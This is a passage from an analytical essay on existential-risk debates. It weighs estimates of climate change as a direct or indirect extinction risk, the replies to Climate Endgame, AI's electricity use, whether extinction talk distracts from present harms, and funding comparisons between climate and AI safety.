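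Democracy protects people best when those who make a decision also bear its consequences, which is often not the case with these harms. Mississippi has an elected government, but most of the estimated deaths from the Southaven turbines occur in other states. The mismatch is greater for carbon dioxide, because many of the people who die will have had no vote in the countries that produced most of the emissions.

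Several critics complained that Cremer and Kemp don't explain how a democratic process would represent future generations, who can't vote. A longtermist could argue that present voters are an unrepresentative minority of everyone the decision affects. That argument is dangerous if it lets a few philosophers claim to speak for trillions of people who can't contradict them, but future people's lack of representation is a real problem.

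Voters may also neglect rare disasters. The typical American would make preventing extinction the top priority only if its chance reached 30 per cent. A government that waited until then would fail to take many precautions that Shulman and Thornley think are worth the money for people alive today.

Citizens' assemblies might do better than elections. Their members have time to hear evidence and don't need to win votes, and the climate assemblies suggest that they will make sacrifices to protect other people. Organisers could recruit members from many countries, as Cremer and Kemp propose, and appoint some to argue for future generations. But somebody has to choose the question, and the surveys on extinction suggest that this choice can change the answer. An assembly might never discuss some harms because of its topic, such as heat deaths if the topic is AI or engineered pandemics if it is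 public health.

An assembly that compared all these problems would probably give more weight to present harms than Bostrom does. It might still favour harms close to home. Americans would have an obvious interest in reducing the soot that kills people in Iowa, but they would have to make more effort to give equal weight to deaths from heat in Niger.

### Reception

Cremer said the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that she and Kemp lost friends and collaborators over it. According to her, some senior researchers tried to stop its publication because they feared it would offend funders, including Open Philanthropy, then one of the field's largest. She said that she and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified. Other reviewers disagreed politely and helped improve the arguments.

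MacAskill replied that he was sorry about the pressure and offered to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Several grantmakers in the field said such criticism would not count against an applicant. One reader had doubted that anyone would advise against publishing for fear of losing funding, but changed his mind after Cremer gave him private details. So the pressure was probably real, even if the funders had not asked for it.

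Many readers thanked Cremer and Kemp, while others thought the paper covered too much ground to argue each point properly. One of the most popular critical comments accused them of skipping obvious replies, particularly on differential technological development. Cremer answered that they meant to identify unanswered questions and took firm positions on only a few, such as the need for more diverse researchers and democratic control of policy. That aim is reasonable for a paper about a whole field, but it leaves much of the case against particular recommendations still to be made.

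## Whether climate change must threaten extinction to be a priority

Climate change almost certainly couldn't kill everyone by itself. That isn't enough to justify the conclusion, which many people who study existential risk have reached, that anyone who wants to protect the long-term future should work on something else. Warming could make other dangers worse, and it will kill a great many people whether or not it does.

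### Direct risks and risk factors

A direct existential risk, such as a very large asteroid impact, could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it couldn't cause one alone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take the term from Ord's *The Precipice* and give the usual example, a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the countries fighting it might use nuclear weapons or spend heavily on developing something worse.

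Risk factors can be large. Ord guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other. He puts the total risk at one in six, so that tenth is about 1.7 percentage points. His estimate for climate change is 1 in 1,000, about a seventeenth as much.

The distinction between direct and indirect risk doesn't by itself make climate change unimportant. The problem arises when people rank dangers by their direct risk and treat indirect risk as an afterthought. That puts climate change at the bottom of the list, because most of the ways it could contribute to an existential catastrophe involve some other danger, such as war.

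### How likely warming is to end humanity

Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the risk since Ord's. The report is more than 400 pages long and began as research for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead built several models of extinction from the direct effects of warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

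The argument starts from how much fossil fuel people could burn. Estimates of the recoverable amount range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, though some studies assume that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes remain in the ground. If people burned all the recoverable fuel, the most likely warming would be 7 °C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable, would require a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, and there isn't enough recoverable fuel to reach it. Life on Earth has also survived several periods more than 17 °C hotter than today.

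80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how extreme warming might kill everyone. Its worst case is about 13 °C of warming, which would happen only if people burned nearly all the recoverable fossil fuel and the clouds that shade the oceans also broke up. Working outdoors in the tropics would then be impossible for most of the year. Even if all the polar ice melted and the sea rose 80 metres, most land would stay above water, and people could still grow food in many places. One expert told the organisation that a world this hot would probably mean hundreds of millions of deaths. The guide puts the chance that climate change directly causes human extinction below 1 in 1,000,000.

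Halstead and 80,000 Hours both think the indirect risk is at least as large as the direct risk, but they have much less evidence to base this on. Halstead's best guess is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. 80,000 Hours guesses 1 in 10,000, down from 1 in 1,000 in an earlier version of its guide. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that scientists also remain unsure about feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, although they have narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

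Thorstad thinks even some of these low estimates are exaggerated. His blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* treats climate change as a test case because its science is much better developed than the study of engineered pandemics or advanced AI. He argues that the routes to catastrophe Ord discusses don't support a figure as high as 1 in 1,000. If careful authors overestimated the risk that is easiest to check, readers should be more suspicious of their estimates for AI and pandemics. His argument supports a lower estimate for climate change, but it also weakens the case for ranking those other risks so far above it.

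If only people now alive count, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths, fewer than the tens of millions that changes in temperature may cause by 2100 under current policies. Most of the expected harm from climate change would then occur in futures where humanity survives. If Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is included, a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction means 100 billion expected lives lost, and the estimate of expected harm depends almost entirely on getting that tiny probability right.

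### How much warming adds to other dangers

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to ask how much a process such as warming raises overall existential risk, given the state of the world at the time, rather than whether it is an existential risk. The increase can be large even if the process could never kill everyone by itself, and it can change from one decade to the next.

Suppose that in a tense world the chance of a great-power war is 0.5 per cent a year, and that warming raises it by a tenth, to 0.55 per cent, through failed harvests and disputes over water. The chance of at least one such war over a century then rises from 39.4 to 42.4 per cent. In a calmer world, where the great powers have settled their main disputes and cut their arsenals, war would be less likely and less dangerous, though warming would still raise its yearly chance by a tenth.

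| Invented figures | Tense world | Calm world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of war without warming | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance of war with warming | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| Extra chance of war over a century | 3 points | 0.9 points |
| Chance that a war leads to existential catastrophe | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Existential risk that warming adds | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 110,000 |
| Extra expected deaths, if a war kills 500 million people | 15 million | 4.5 million |

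The climate is the same in both worlds, but warming adds about 33 times as much existential risk in the tense one. Asking only whether warming could kill everyone would miss this difference, because the answer is "no" in both. The last row also matters because, in the tense world, the extra chance of a war that kills 500 million people leads to more expected deaths than the 9 million heat deaths in Bressler's projection for 2.4 °C. Such a war would still fall below the 10 per cent threshold for a global catastrophe.

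The example also shows how easily one can get almost any answer by changing numbers that nobody knows. Halstead did address the question Cremer and Kemp prefer, by modelling how warming affects the risk of great-power war, and still got a very low figure. He thinks the most plausible route is that warming damages farming and leads to civil war, which then draws in other countries. He finds it hard to see how this would cause a war between the United States and Russia or China. It is more plausible for India and Pakistan, or India and China, but he thinks other causes of conflict matter much more there as well.

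Most of the disagreement is about how much of the danger of war comes from warming. If great-power war contributes 1.7 percentage points of existential risk, as Ord guessed, and warming accounts for 1 per cent of that, warming adds about 1 in 6,000. For warming to add only 1 in 100,000, it would have to account for less than a thousandth of the danger. That may be right, but historians can't agree on the causes of past wars, so it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of it.

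### Halstead and the critics of his method

Critics online complained that the report neglected cascades, in which one failure sets off others. For example, a drought might lead several countries to ban food exports, and the higher prices might bring down a government elsewhere. The critics thought cascades called for a different method from adding up direct and indirect risks.

Halstead replied that every risk must be either direct or indirect, so a report that assesses both correctly has assessed all the risk. He said he had considered tipping points and the ways climate change might lead to war, and asked which cascade he had missed. He also rejected the idea that modern society is so tightly connected that mild changes in climate could bring it down.

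It is fair to ask critics for a specific mechanism, but the reply doesn't settle the matter, because a researcher's list of risks can be incomplete even when its two categories cover every possible risk. *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about economic models. Most leave out war and mass migration because these are hard to model, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is. A reassuring forecast of economic growth is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, though the author adds that the omission is no reason to think the risk is high.

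S. J. Beard, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also thinks that a gradual breakdown of connected systems is the most likely way for climate change to end civilisation. In Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a write-up of a podcast interview, Beard recommends fault tree analysis, a method engineers use for critical systems. They start with a failure, list what could directly cause it and in what combinations, then do the same for each cause. Beard acknowledges that the global food system kept working when COVID-19 disrupted much of the world's economy, which is some evidence against such a breakdown.

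### *Climate Endgame*

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists know too little about the worst that climate change could do, and they call for more research on it. Research concentrates on warming of 1.5 to 2 °C, partly because governments have adopted those targets and partly because climate scientists don't want to seem alarmist. Text-mining studies suggest that warming of at least 3 °C gets less coverage than its likelihood warrants in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

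Changes in climate have contributed to the collapse or transformation of earlier societies. Warming could also start a war or help a disease spread, and several smaller shocks could combine into a general breakdown. Warming could also create latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. For instance, a hot country that depends on imported grain might manage well in peacetime but starve after a nuclear war stopped trade.

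"Climate Endgame" defines an "extinction threat" as "a plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk". Climate change could meet this definition without being able to kill everyone by itself, so the definition avoids the question that Cremer and Kemp dislike.

The paper's best-known figure is that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, under a scenario with fairly high emissions and high population growth. Such places now make up 0.8 per cent of the Earth's land, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, and about 30 million people live in them. Many of the 2 billion would live in countries that are already politically unstable. The figure measures exposure, not deaths, and the 30 million people show that such heat is survivable, at least for some. But a farm labourer in a poor and crowded country will have fewer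 ways to cope than an office worker in the Gulf.

Warming also threatens food production. At 2 °C of warming, there is a 7 per cent chance in any year that the four main maize-growing regions will lose more than a tenth of their production. At 4 °C, the chance is 86 per cent.

Kemp and colleagues propose research on long-term extreme states of the climate, how warming could cause mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and how all of this interacts with other global dangers. They expect famine, extreme weather, war and insect-borne diseases to cause the most deaths. They also want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of its 14 special reports had covered.

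Kemp and Cremer object to sorting dangers by whether each could cause extinction alone, because this makes it easy to overlook the combinations of dangers that *Climate Endgame* describes. Kemp is not asking people to pay less attention to extreme outcomes.

### The letters against it

Several groups responded in the same journal. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, argue that scientists already concentrate too much on extreme scenarios. About half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts refer to very high emissions paths that many experts now consider implausible. The 2 billion figure is based on a somewhat lower path, but one that still assumes heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy. Under a more realistic path, Burgess and colleagues expect 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100 and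 continued income growth almost everywhere.

They are probably right about the emissions. But the 2 billion figure corresponds to about 2.8 °C of warming, and Halstead estimates that 2.7 °C is the most likely warming by 2100 under current policies. On the likelier path, the heat would arrive about 30 years later, and the number of people exposed to it would depend largely on population growth in the hottest countries.

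In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that a hot scenario is not the same as a catastrophe. Researchers can study 5 °C of warming without considering war or famine, while a fragile world could suffer a catastrophe at a lower temperature. The paper lists five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response to them, the effects on people, the fragility of societies, and the measures people take in response. If each layer independently has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it at all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

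This arithmetic is of limited use. The 99 per cent figure is an assumption, and using 99.9 per cent instead would give a risk of only 0.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that failure at any one layer is enough, but high emissions would kill a tenth of humanity only if the later layers went badly too. If catastrophe required a 1 per cent failure at every layer, and the layers were independent, the chance would be 1 in 10 billion. The reply acknowledges that the layers aren't independent, so the true risk is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be worked out from this example.

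Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, supports the research but complains that the paper ignores decades of work on disasters. Some of that work found that everyday disasters tend to harm people more over the long run than rare catastrophes do. Kelman mentions this finding only briefly, but it is a good reason not to treat the study of extremes as a substitute for work on ordinary floods and heatwaves. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kelman*, accept that the older research is valuable but point out that little of it considers human extinction. They also defend their use of tipping points, which Kelman called uncritical.

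Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, are concerned that research on catastrophe will make people feel hopeless. They would rather help communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people plan how to cut emissions and protect themselves. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, see no conflict between the two programmes and no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks makes people give up. In one study that Bhowmik and colleagues cite, worry was the best predictor of support for climate policy.

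The legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig wanted a new scientific agency to study extreme scenarios and thought governments might need to plan unpopular measures such as forced relocation. *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) rejects planning such measures without democratic control, partly because large schemes designed by experts have often backfired. This position is consistent with Kemp's earlier work with Cremer.

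### The case for working on something else

Halstead and 80,000 Hours have another argument for working on other problems, which doesn't depend on how anyone classifies risks. They ask where one more person or dollar would do the most good, given what others are already doing. 80,000 Hours reports more than $600 billion of climate spending in 2020, compared with about $1 billion a year for preventing catastrophic pandemics. An extra million dollars may therefore achieve more against pandemics, even if climate change is the larger problem.

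Halstead claims that the conclusion holds even if only people alive today matter, which can be roughly checked using his figures. In 2022, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, implied a 7 per cent chance that synthetic biology would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.7 per cent chance that it would kill more than 95 per cent. At today's population, that means at least 106 million expected deaths. This is a few times the likely death toll from temperature under current policies, but spending to prevent such biological disasters is hundreds of times lower than spending on climate change.

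If the forecasts are even roughly right, this is a strong argument for donors to consider pandemics, and it doesn't require anyone to dismiss 83 million deaths as trivial. But nobody has a track record of predicting engineered pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity, whereas heat is already killing people. The argument also applies only to extra resources. Halstead calls climate change one of the world's most important problems, helped to set up a fund for climate charities and wants governments to spend more on it.

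Torres thinks that longtermists play down the danger of climate change. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay in Current Affairs, Torres criticises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for saying that climate change isn't an existential risk unless there is a runaway scenario. Torres accepts that such a scenario is unlikely but expects serious effects without one, including lethal heatwaves, famines, mass migration and wars.

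Tallinn's remark and Torres's list can both be correct. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to Torres, recommends separating disagreements about values, facts and terms. This dispute is partly about terms. If "existential" means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, a famine that kills 50 million people may not be existential. But many readers will take "not existential" to mean "not very serious", and people who use the technical meaning in public should expect that.

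Torres (2022), in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, goes further and accuses Halstead, 80,000 Hours and others of giving a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis. This is an unfair description of what they wrote. One reader replied with passages in which they warn that warming could destabilise society and push millions of people into poverty.

Torres has a better case against a passage in *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill guesses that farming would still be possible after 15 °C of warming because the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Another reader, who agreed with Torres, pointed out that the lethal limit is about 45 to 47 °C, but crops can lose nearly their whole yield at about 30 to 34 °C if the heat comes while they flower, so plants can survive and still produce almost no food. Asking how many people would starve, and not only whether farming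 would survive, might have revealed this mistake, though the mistake doesn't show that 15 °C of warming would cause extinction.

### AI's electricity as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI systems well short of human-level intelligence could be a risk factor, raising existential risk by contributing to arms races, cyberattacks, mass surveillance or the spread of false information. Electricity use is a small part of their argument. They mention that training AI models uses a lot of energy, but also that oil and gas companies use AI to find more fuel and that false information makes it harder for the public to agree on climate policy.

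Their energy figures are out of date. They cite a 2019 estimate that training a single language model emits 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That estimate was for a procedure that used an unusual amount of computing, because it tried out many possible designs for a model. They also say that the technology industry caused 3 to 3.6 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, but most of that had little to do with AI. The total for all data centres is now a better measure. The International Energy Agency put it at 182 million tonnes for 2024, about 600,000 times the estimate for that training procedure, and it is likely to grow.

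Even so, the warming from data centres adds little to existential risk. If they emitted five times as much carbon dioxide every year until 2100 as they did in 2024, the total would be about 68 billion tonnes. The IPCC's best estimate is that each trillion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45 °C, so this would add about 0.03 °C. In the invented tense world, if 2.7 °C of warming adds 1 in 3,400 to existential risk and the added risk is proportional to warming, data centres would add about 1 in 300,000.

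The deaths from ordinary warming are a much better reason to care about this electricity. At Bressler's rates, the 2024 emissions alone would cause 19,000 to 41,000 deaths by 2100, and that estimate doesn't depend on a chain of guesses about war. AI has become far more capable since 2022, so the other routes Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, such as an arms race between states or help with designing dangerous viruses, are now more concerning risk factors than its power supply.

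## Effects of extinction talk on attention and policy

Many people who have never read Bostrom's arithmetic have heard that AI or climate change could end humanity. Critics say such talk does harm, whether or not it is true, by drawing attention and money away from people who are already suffering. Both the complaint and the research on it come mostly from debates about AI. For climate change, the best evidence is in the arguments that influential people have used to decide what to fund and build.

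### The distraction argument

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned complaints like this into an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.
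2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI causes today.

For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They find little support for any of the four effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from AI, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Interest in AI ethics also held steady or grew while extinction became a popular topic.

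This is a good answer to anyone who thinks present harms have dropped out of the debate. It is a weaker answer to the claim that extinction talk reduces the attention they get, since interest in them might have grown faster without it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. They also defend a British AI safety summit's emphasis on existential risk by comparing it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of air pollution. But time at a summit is limited, so the comparison also shows one topic displacing another.

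### Headlines and concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

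The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some results would look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and values below 0.05 are usually considered significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
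| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

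Only the fall of 0.42 points fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The paper's title is therefore slightly too strong, but its text is right that there is no consistent evidence that the headlines made people care less about immediate harms. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

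These experiments can't show what happens to budgets, laws or research agendas. A person can rate two dangers equally high, but a government has to divide limited money between them. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, extinction risk looked like a much higher priority when people didn't have to rank it against other issues. Participants in the experiments also answered right after reading five headlines, while an official may hear the same message from advisers for years. The immediate harms in the experiments were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results may not carry over to deaths from heat or soot. To find out whether extinction talk displaces other work, researchers would have to follow grants or legislation over time and estimate what would have happened without such talk.

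Extinction talk may not divert the public's attention from other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, extinction talk is too weak to distract most voters, though it could still change the priorities of a few wealthy donors.

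### Where donors put their money

Climate change still gets far more charitable money than extinction risk. According to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, a record and about 2.1 per cent of all philanthropy. The head of ClimateWorks told the Packard Foundation that giving seemed to have held steady or risen in 2025.

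Nobody publishes an equivalent total for existential risk, but Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists the main funders of AI safety. These funders gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.9 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total. That total is approximate because some funders give through others, and *AI safety funder bulletin* says the $409 million covers only published grants. The total also leaves out most work on pandemics and nuclear war, and it includes some AI safety research that has nothing to do with extinction.

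Climate donations were roughly 20 to 30 times as large as AI safety donations in 2025. This makes it unlikely that concern about extinction has taken over philanthropy, but such concern could still draw money away from other causes within a single organisation. Coefficient Giving reportedly gave away about $1 billion in 2025, so its published grants for AI and other catastrophic risks were about 40 per cent of the total. It also funds global health, which competes with those risks for the same money.

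Defenders of such spending say the next dollar should go to a neglected problem even if another problem is larger. They argue that returns diminish because the first donors pay for the best projects. In a simple model, each doubling of spending on a problem does the same amount of good, so the good done by the next dollar is proportional to S/x, where S is the size of the problem and x is what people already spend on it.

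Suppose that climate change is ten times as large a problem as AI risk and equally easy to make progress on. If climate receives $15 billion and AI safety receives its 2025 figure, climate gets about 26 times as much money, so the next dollar does about 2.6 times as much good in AI safety. If AI safety spending rises to $1.9 billion, the ratio falls to about eight, and the next dollar does slightly more good on climate. The argument for giving to AI safety therefore gets weaker as donors act on it. Counting government and business spending would mostly favour AI safety, because the world spends about $2 trillion a year on clean energy.

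Whether a problem looks neglected also depends on how broadly it is defined. The ClimateWorks figure is for cutting emissions, and most of the money stays in the United States and Europe. Protecting farm labourers in Niger from heat could be badly neglected even though climate change as a whole isn't. Someone who takes neglectedness seriously should look for gaps like this as well as for neglected extinction risks.

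### Bill Gates's climate memo

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued that a "doomsday outlook" on climate change was diverting resources from the best ways to improve lives in a warming world. In *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), a memo published shortly before the COP30 climate summit in Brazil, he wrote that warming "will not lead to humanity's demise" and that more of the limited aid money should go to health and farming.

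Most of his case rests on numbers that don't depend on extinction. Hot weather kills around 500,000 people a year by his figures, while health problems linked to poverty kill about 8 million. Gavi, an international fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, or about $1,160 per life. At Bressler's rate of one death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide, cutting emissions would have to cost about 26 cents a tonne to save lives at that price by 2100. Some emission cuts pay for themselves. Replacing an expensive coal plant with solar power, for example, saves money and also prevents deaths from soot. But a donor who wants to save lives soon will usually do better with vaccines.

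Worland (2025) reports in *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo* that Gates told journalists he would accept another 0.1 °C of warming to get rid of malaria. Country-level estimates by Bressler and colleagues imply that each 0.1 °C causes roughly 180,000 extra deaths a year near the end of the century, while malaria now kills about 600,000 people a year. On these numbers it would be a good trade, at least until economic growth or better medicine reduced malaria deaths anyway. But no one can make this trade, and most criticism of the memo was about which trade-offs are real.

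*The Bill Gates Memo* (Covering Climate Now, 2025) records a discussion in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather pointed out that most of the $2 trillion for clean energy goes to building it in middle-income countries. He added that if the United States cut its support for renewable power, it wouldn't send the savings to vaccine programmes. Katharine Hayhoe, another climate scientist, objected to treating climate change as one more bucket to fill after poverty and disease. She called it a hole in all the other buckets, because it makes hunger and disease worse. The host said Gates had left out the deaths from burning fossil fuels.

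The Breakthrough Institute's *Of Course Prioritizing Climate Change Means Deprioritizing Other Things* sides with Gates. It cites an analysis by the charity CARE International, which found that most of the public climate finance reported by rich countries came directly out of their development aid. Hausfather and the institute are both right, because they are talking about different money. Aid spent on a solar farm in a poor country can't also pay for a clinic, and Hausfather allowed that more aid should perhaps go to health. But this tradeoff within aid is no reason for rich countries to cut their own emissions more slowly, since those emissions cause much of the climate damage.

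Gates's claim that heat deaths have been falling for some time is also weak. The Lancet Countdown estimates that heat deaths have risen since the 1990s, even per person.

Gates's opening about humanity's demise adds nothing to his case and probably made it harder to understand. Daniel Swain, another scientist in the discussion, said it implies that anything between "totally fine" and the end of the world is manageable. Gates doesn't believe that. He calls climate change a very important problem and says that every tenth of a degree prevented is hugely beneficial. But Media Matters reports that President Trump announced he had won the "War on the Climate Change Hoax", and that Gates called such reactions a "gigantic misreading". Worland points out that climate change probably won't end civilisation, but that a problem doesn't have to do so to be worth worrying about.

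### Describing climate change as extinction

Hayhoe called the memo's opening a straw man. She said she had never seen a scientific paper claiming that climate change would make humanity extinct in this century or the next couple. The Breakthrough Institute offered *Climate Endgame* as a counterexample, but in that paper Kemp and colleagues called for research on whether extinction could happen and did not predict it.

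The institute has a better case about public debate. In 2023 President Biden called climate change "the ultimate threat to humanity". Greta Thunberg, the Swedish activist, had earlier quoted a scientist who thought it would wipe out humanity. Covering Climate Now, which hosted the discussion, also calls climate change an "existential threat". So Gates was answering a claim that prominent people do make, though few climate scientists would defend it.

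The geographer Mike Hulme has criticised this language for years. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, Hulme (2025) agrees with Gates and describes the risk as real but relative, "not existential". He thinks controlling the global temperature is a poor target by itself, and he would rather pursue wider goals for human and ecological welfare. Those goals leave room for concern about heat deaths. But emissions still need some kind of target, because a health ministry can't protect people from unlimited warming.

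Supporters of the strong language can say that it works. According to the Breakthrough Institute, activists used it to move climate change up the Democratic Party's list of priorities. In 2022 the party passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included large subsidies for clean energy but not the child tax credit that many Democrats wanted. This is good evidence that priorities compete in a legislature, but weaker evidence that talk of extinction decided the outcome, because other parts of the climate campaign, such as jobs and cheaper energy, also appealed to politicians.

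It is also unclear whether such messages make people act or give up. Kemp and colleagues doubted that they cause resignation, partly because worried people tend to support climate policy. But worry is different from believing that humanity will die out whatever happens, which leaves people no reason to cut emissions. An accurate description of the danger gives them a reason at any temperature, because each further tonne adds to the death toll.

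### Extinction risk and impatience

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, use an economic model to argue that fear of extinction might even make people less willing to prevent it. In the model, everyone has the same chance m of dying in any year, whatever their age, and humanity has a constant chance M of extinction. These two risks are people's only reasons to prefer the present to the future.

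A selfish person in this model gives a benefit t years away a weight of (1 − M)ᵗ(1 − m)ᵗ, because they may not live to enjoy it. Someone who cares just as much about their descendants, in a family whose size stays constant, uses (1 − M)ᵗ, because their descendants can still enjoy the benefit after they die, unless humanity goes extinct. If such a person raises their estimate of M from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the weight of a benefit 50 years away falls from 95 to 61 per cent.

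Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to prevent it, except through measures that people believe will actually lower the risk. This exception is large, because prevention is meant to lower the risk. But even these measures can be worth less when the risk is higher. If life is equally good every year and M is the yearly risk of extinction, the future is worth 1/M years. Permanently cutting a yearly risk of 1 per cent by a tenth adds 11 years to that value, while cutting a risk of 10 per cent by a tenth adds only about one.

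The paradox disappears for people who start out believing that the risk is zero. They see no point in prevention, so learning that the risk is 0.1 per cent should make them more willing to pay for it. Growiec and Prettner think that governments now behave as if the risk were close to zero. If they are right, acknowledging the risk would probably help. They give no evidence that people who fear extinction are less patient.

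If extinction talk makes people more impatient, they would care less about preventing deaths from carbon dioxide, because most of the deaths from a tonne of it come late in the century. They might care more about soot, because cleaner power plants save lives within a few years.

### Betting on AI to fix the climate

Hopes for the distant future can also draw attention away from present harms. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus replies that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and questions whether AI is valuable enough to justify the bet. Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs. According to Jacobin's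 *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI" in September 2026. Huang also expected the world to use much more fossil fuel within four or five years.

One argument for letting data centres expand despite their emissions is that the world will miss its climate goals anyway, that AI will save more carbon than it emits, and that limiting its emissions would slow AI down.

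Missing the climate targets strengthens the case for limits, because by Bressler's estimates each additional tonne emitted kills more people in a hotter world. Governments chose where to set the targets, and emissions still cause harm after the world has missed them.

AI may well save a lot of carbon. In Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), the investor Andrew Beebe argues that these benefits justify the risks, and mentions a 17-week Google trial on 2,400 transatlantic flights. Others in the industry hope AI will lead to better batteries, fusion power or cheaper ways to remove carbon from the air.

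The evidence for claims that AI will benefit the climate is often poor. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for environmental campaign groups, examined prominent claims of this kind. Only 26 per cent cited published academic research, and 36 per cent cited nothing. Joshi traced Google's claim that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10 per cent to a consulting firm's blog post, which had extrapolated the figure from the firm's experience with clients. Most of the claims were about older kinds of AI that do narrow tasks, while most of the growth in electricity use comes from generative systems such as chatbots. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

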